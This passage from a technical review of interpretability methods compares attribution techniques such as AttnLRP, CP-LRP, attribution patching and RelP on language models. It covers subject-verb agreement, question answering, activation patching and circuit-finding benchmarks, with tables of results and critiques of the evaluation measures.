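The parser marks the word that determines the verb's form in English grammar, but the model may have used other words too. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. An attribution that gave most of its relevance to "these" might describe the model correctly and still be counted as a miss. A model could also favor plural verbs in general, since 67% of the sentences need one.

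The distracting nouns make the benchmark more informative because they match the wrong verb form. A model that is right more than 90% of the time must therefore usually get the number from the subject or from words that agree with it, so a method that finds the subject no more often than chance is probably missing something important. It is harder to say whether a method with 0.88 is more faithful than one with 0.69, because the model may have relied on another word in some of the sentences that account for the second method's extra misses.

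The benchmark also measures how much of a method's positive relevance falls on the subject. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP had the largest share of any method, but it was only 39%. Even when the subject is marked correctly, the annotation cannot show whether the other 61% reflects words that helped the model or errors in the attribution.

The other measure counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. AttnLRP got 38% of tokens right on the same model, while random scores got 50%. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong, because scores don't have to change sign at the edge of the subject. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but it also shows how much the result depends on what one expects a good attribution to look like.

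Mistakes in the annotation can matter more than the choice of method. An earlier version of this test, from the paper that introduced ALTI-Logit, always marked the first subject in the sentence, even when the verb had a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank was about 0.60 with those marks and 0.81 with the corrected ones. The new marks also contain some parser errors, but Arras and colleagues doubt that these noticeably affect the comparison between methods.

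### Finding the answer in a passage

Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test with SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators marked the words that answer each question. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly and checked whether the token with the highest relevance was part of the marked answer:

| Method | Mixtral 8x7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
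| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On Mixtral, gradient times input found the answer more often than CP-LRP, although only CP-LRP conserves relevance. On Flan-T5, CP-LRP did far better. The models differ mainly in that Mixtral has gated MLPs and routers, both of which CP-LRP freezes, while Flan-T5 has only standard attention and MLP layers.

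To see which rules mattered, Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP on Mixtral and switched to AttnLRP's rules in one type of layer after another. The last column shows how well the tokens with positive relevance overlap with the marked answer, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Rules | Top token in the answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP's rules in attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
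| Also at the gates | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Also at the routers | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Each change improved both measures. As on Llama 2, conservation cannot explain the gain at the gates. Nor can it explain the gain at the routers, which also conserve relevance when frozen. The router's contribution looks largest relative to its small share of the model, but its gain might have been different if the researchers had changed it first.

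Achtibat and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility and use deletion to measure faithfulness. They acknowledge that the test assumes the model relies only on the marked answer, which "is not entirely accurate". In one of their examples, Mixtral answered "France" when asked in which country Normandy is located. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the passage, and CP-LRP gave the most to "Normandy". The test counts CP-LRP's result as a miss, but the model could hardly have picked the right country without information about which region the question named.

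The test also rewards methods for finding the words that the model repeats. A program that searched the passage for the words of the answer would score very well without looking at the model. This may partly explain why AtMan did well here but poorly in the deletion tests on Llama 2. There it scored −0.20 on movie reviews, slightly worse than a random order, and 3.31 on Wikipedia, less than a third of AttnLRP's score. The tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a method that does well on annotated answers can still do poorly when words are deleted.

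### Replacing an activation

Activation patching measures the effect of a component directly. It uses two prompts that call for different outputs, the original prompt $x$ and a patch prompt $x'$. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the activation of one component $n$ with the value it has on the patch prompt. The effect is the change in some measure $\mathcal L$ of the output, usually a difference between two logits:

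$$c(n)=\mathcal L\big(x\;\text{with}\;n(x')\;\text{in place of}\;n(x)\big)-\mathcal L(x)$$

A common example is indirect object identification. A model should continue "Then, Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a drink to" with "John". In the patch prompt, the two people swap roles, so the right answer is "Mary". If replacing one attention head's output with its output from the patch prompt sharply lowers the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", the original output carried information about who was giving and who was receiving.

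The inserted values come from a real prompt, so they are less artificial than zeros, but the mix of old and new activations might still never occur naturally. The result also depends on the patch prompt. A head that does the same thing on both prompts gets an effect of zero, even if the model would fail without it. Patching one component at a time also misses components that can substitute for each other, like the two soldiers in Edin and colleagues' firing squad.

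The main disadvantage of activation patching is that every component needs its own run of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLPs, which is a manageable number to patch. But the same models have roughly 230,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies each component's change in activation by the derivative of the output measure on the original prompt:

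$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Its formula resembles gradient times input, but uses the change in the activation instead of the activation, and it fails for similar reasons. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that saturation can make it underestimate a component that matters. A common remedy is to apply integrated gradients between the two prompts, but this takes several backward passes.

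*RelP* keeps the single backward pass and changes the derivative instead. LRP gives an activation $a_i$ a relevance of $R_i=a_i\rho_i$, where the multiplier $\rho_i$ depends on the rules in the later layers. Relevance patching, or RelP, uses these multipliers in place of the derivatives:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\rho(n)$$

In code, one freezes the same parts of the model as for ordinary LRP and then runs attribution patching as usual.

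### What the multipliers conserve

If all the rules conserve relevance, summing $a_i\rho_i$ over a layer gives the output measure on the original prompt. Patching replaces $a_i$ with the change in the activation, and the new sum may not equal the difference in output between the two prompts. DeepLIFT's multipliers guarantee this equality because they depend on both prompts, while RelP's depend only on the original. RelP's total is guaranteed to be right only if the patch sets every activation in the layer to zero and the model then outputs zero.

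A normalization layer shows when this matters. Take the RMSNorm example from earlier, with an input vector of (3, 4) and the sum of the two normalized entries, 1.980, as the output. The table compares the two estimates for three different patches:

| Vector patched in | Actual change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.980 | 0 | −1.980 |
| (5, 0) | −0.566 | 0.226 | −0.566 |
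| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 1.980 |

The vector (5, 0) has the same length as (3, 4), so the divisor stays the same and RelP's estimate is exact, but attribution patching gets the sign wrong. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) and points in the same direction, so the output after normalization doesn't change. Attribution patching correctly predicts this from the derivative, but RelP predicts that the output will double.

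RelP should therefore work best when patching changes the direction of the residual stream more than its length. This seems likely for indirect object identification, where the two prompts differ only in the positions of the names. The assumption is less safe for two unrelated prompts, or for components that work by changing the normalization divisor, such as entropy neurons.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

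*RelP* compares both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The prompts follow three templates. The table gives the correlation of attribution patching with the real effects, followed by the correlation of RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
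| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

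RelP's estimates were closer to activation patching results than attribution patching's were in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where both methods did very well. RelP improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates for these outputs had almost no correlation with the effects measured by activation patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956.

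Both methods did much worse on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. RelP still improved on attribution patching there, but with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62, many components could still be in the wrong order. One model is too little evidence to tell whether size is the cause. This matters because researchers most need estimates that take little compute when they study large models.

Nanda had already suggested that attribution patching fails in the residual stream because the activations there are large and LayerNorm makes their effect far from linear. He also found its estimates unreliable for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which acts as a kind of extension of the embedding. Extreme values heavily affect this type of correlation, so a large error at that MLP could account for much of the low score of 0.195.

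### Which rules were responsible?

The researchers used the frozen-scale rule for normalization and the identity rule for GELU and SiLU in every model. They also used the half rule for the gated MLPs in Qwen2 and Gemma 2. They used no special rule for attention, although *RelP* lists frozen attention weights among the available rules.

*RelP* contains no experiment that removes one rule at a time. However, GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so their large improvements cannot come from the half rule, which leaves the normalization and identity rules. Freezing the normalization divisor accounted for most of the improvement in Ali and colleagues' deletion tests, and the identity rule made little difference in MambaLRP's ablation. Normalization is therefore the more likely explanation, though neither earlier experiment measured the effects of patching.

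These experiments had no special rule for attention and used ordinary derivatives there. The multipliers still matched real patching closely on most models, even though ordinary derivatives do not conserve relevance through attention. Because the gains were smaller for attention outputs, the researchers suggested that choosing attention rules more carefully could help.

Correlation does not depend on scale, so it cannot show whether the total is right. If every estimate were exactly twice the real effect, the correlation would still be 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LRP's multipliers identify the components that matter on this task, but only weak evidence about the size of each effect.

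### Changing single neurons

Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on neurons that AttnLRP had identified as relevant. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons for this prediction, in layer 17, was most active on texts about cold weather. For another prompt, which the model completed with "sweets", the most relevant neuron promoted words about candy. When the researchers switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

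This shows that the neurons can influence the output, but it is a weak test of the attribution. Strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes words about candy would probably produce such words regardless of the neuron's original relevance. The researchers also did not compare these neurons with neurons selected by another method.

### Finding circuits

A more systematic test selects the highest-scoring components and checks whether they can do the task without the rest of the model. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. They replace the activations of everything outside the circuit $C$ with averages over a dataset and compute

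$$\frac{\mathcal L(C)-\mathcal L(\varnothing)}{\mathcal L(M)-\mathcal L(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the unmodified model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. The result is 1 if the circuit reproduces the model's full performance. Papers on circuits call this number "faithfulness", which is narrower than the general meaning of the word. They also average out the circuit itself and check that the performance falls to zero.

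*RelP* ran this test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. It used both neurons and features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers used 300 examples to choose the circuits and another 100 to test them.

With one backward pass, RelP found circuits that did about as well as those integrated gradients found with ten, one for each step along its path. For circuits made of neurons, RelP did somewhat better. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The test left out the first third of each circuit because components in early layers tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test examples.

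In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, again with subject-verb agreement. They also froze the attention weights, which, together with the half rule at the gates, makes the rules conserve relevance at every layer. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, but not for sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which removed the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on a broader benchmark of circuit-finding methods.

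This is encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because the team had developed the same method as *RelP* at the same time. It also doesn't show whether freezing the attention weights helped, because the two studies differ in their models and test sentences as well as in their attention rules.

Arora and colleagues also ran a version without patch prompts, which are often hard to write for ordinary text. They used zero as the reference for every activation:

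$$\hat c(n)=n(x)\,\rho(n)$$

This is just the component's ordinary LRP relevance. They report the same overall findings as with patch prompts.

### When two good methods disagree

Li and Subramani found much less agreement between RelP and a method based on integrated gradients than these results suggest. They tested both methods on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they ranked the attention heads and MLPs by each method's scores, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36.

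They then kept the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either one:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The two methods on the same task, heads and MLPs | 0.23 |
| The two methods on the same task, neurons | 0.16 |
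| Integrated gradients on two different tasks, heads and MLPs | 0.56 |

Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, partly because integrated gradients kept selecting the same MLPs. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in its circuits were MLPs.

A low rank correlation does not by itself contradict the high correlations in *RelP*. Ranks give equal weight to hundreds of components with almost no effect, whose order is largely arbitrary, while the correlation in *RelP* depends mainly on the components with the largest effects. But the small overlap between the circuits is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on the components ranked near the top.

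Li and Subramani did not check either method's scores against real activation patching, so their results do not show which method was closer to it. They tested the circuits by setting all their components to zero. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and type. Two quite different sets of components can therefore both matter to a task.

The circuits of heads and MLPs were not very specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was better but still small, at 5.4 points. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. Only 4.5% of the neurons listed for a typical example were also in the task's circuit under RelP, and 3.9% under integrated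 gradients.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists RelP among the methods that improve circuit discovery, but argues that none of the existing alternatives shows how reliable an estimate is for a particular activation. A correlation of 0.95 on one task is of limited help on another, where the same method might do far worse.

Activation patching is still practical for a short list of components, so one can use RelP to choose the list and then check it by patching. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models learn subject-verb agreement, takes this approach. It uses RelP as a "hypothesis generator" to find neurons that might matter, then uses a form of patching to trace which attention heads those neurons depend on.
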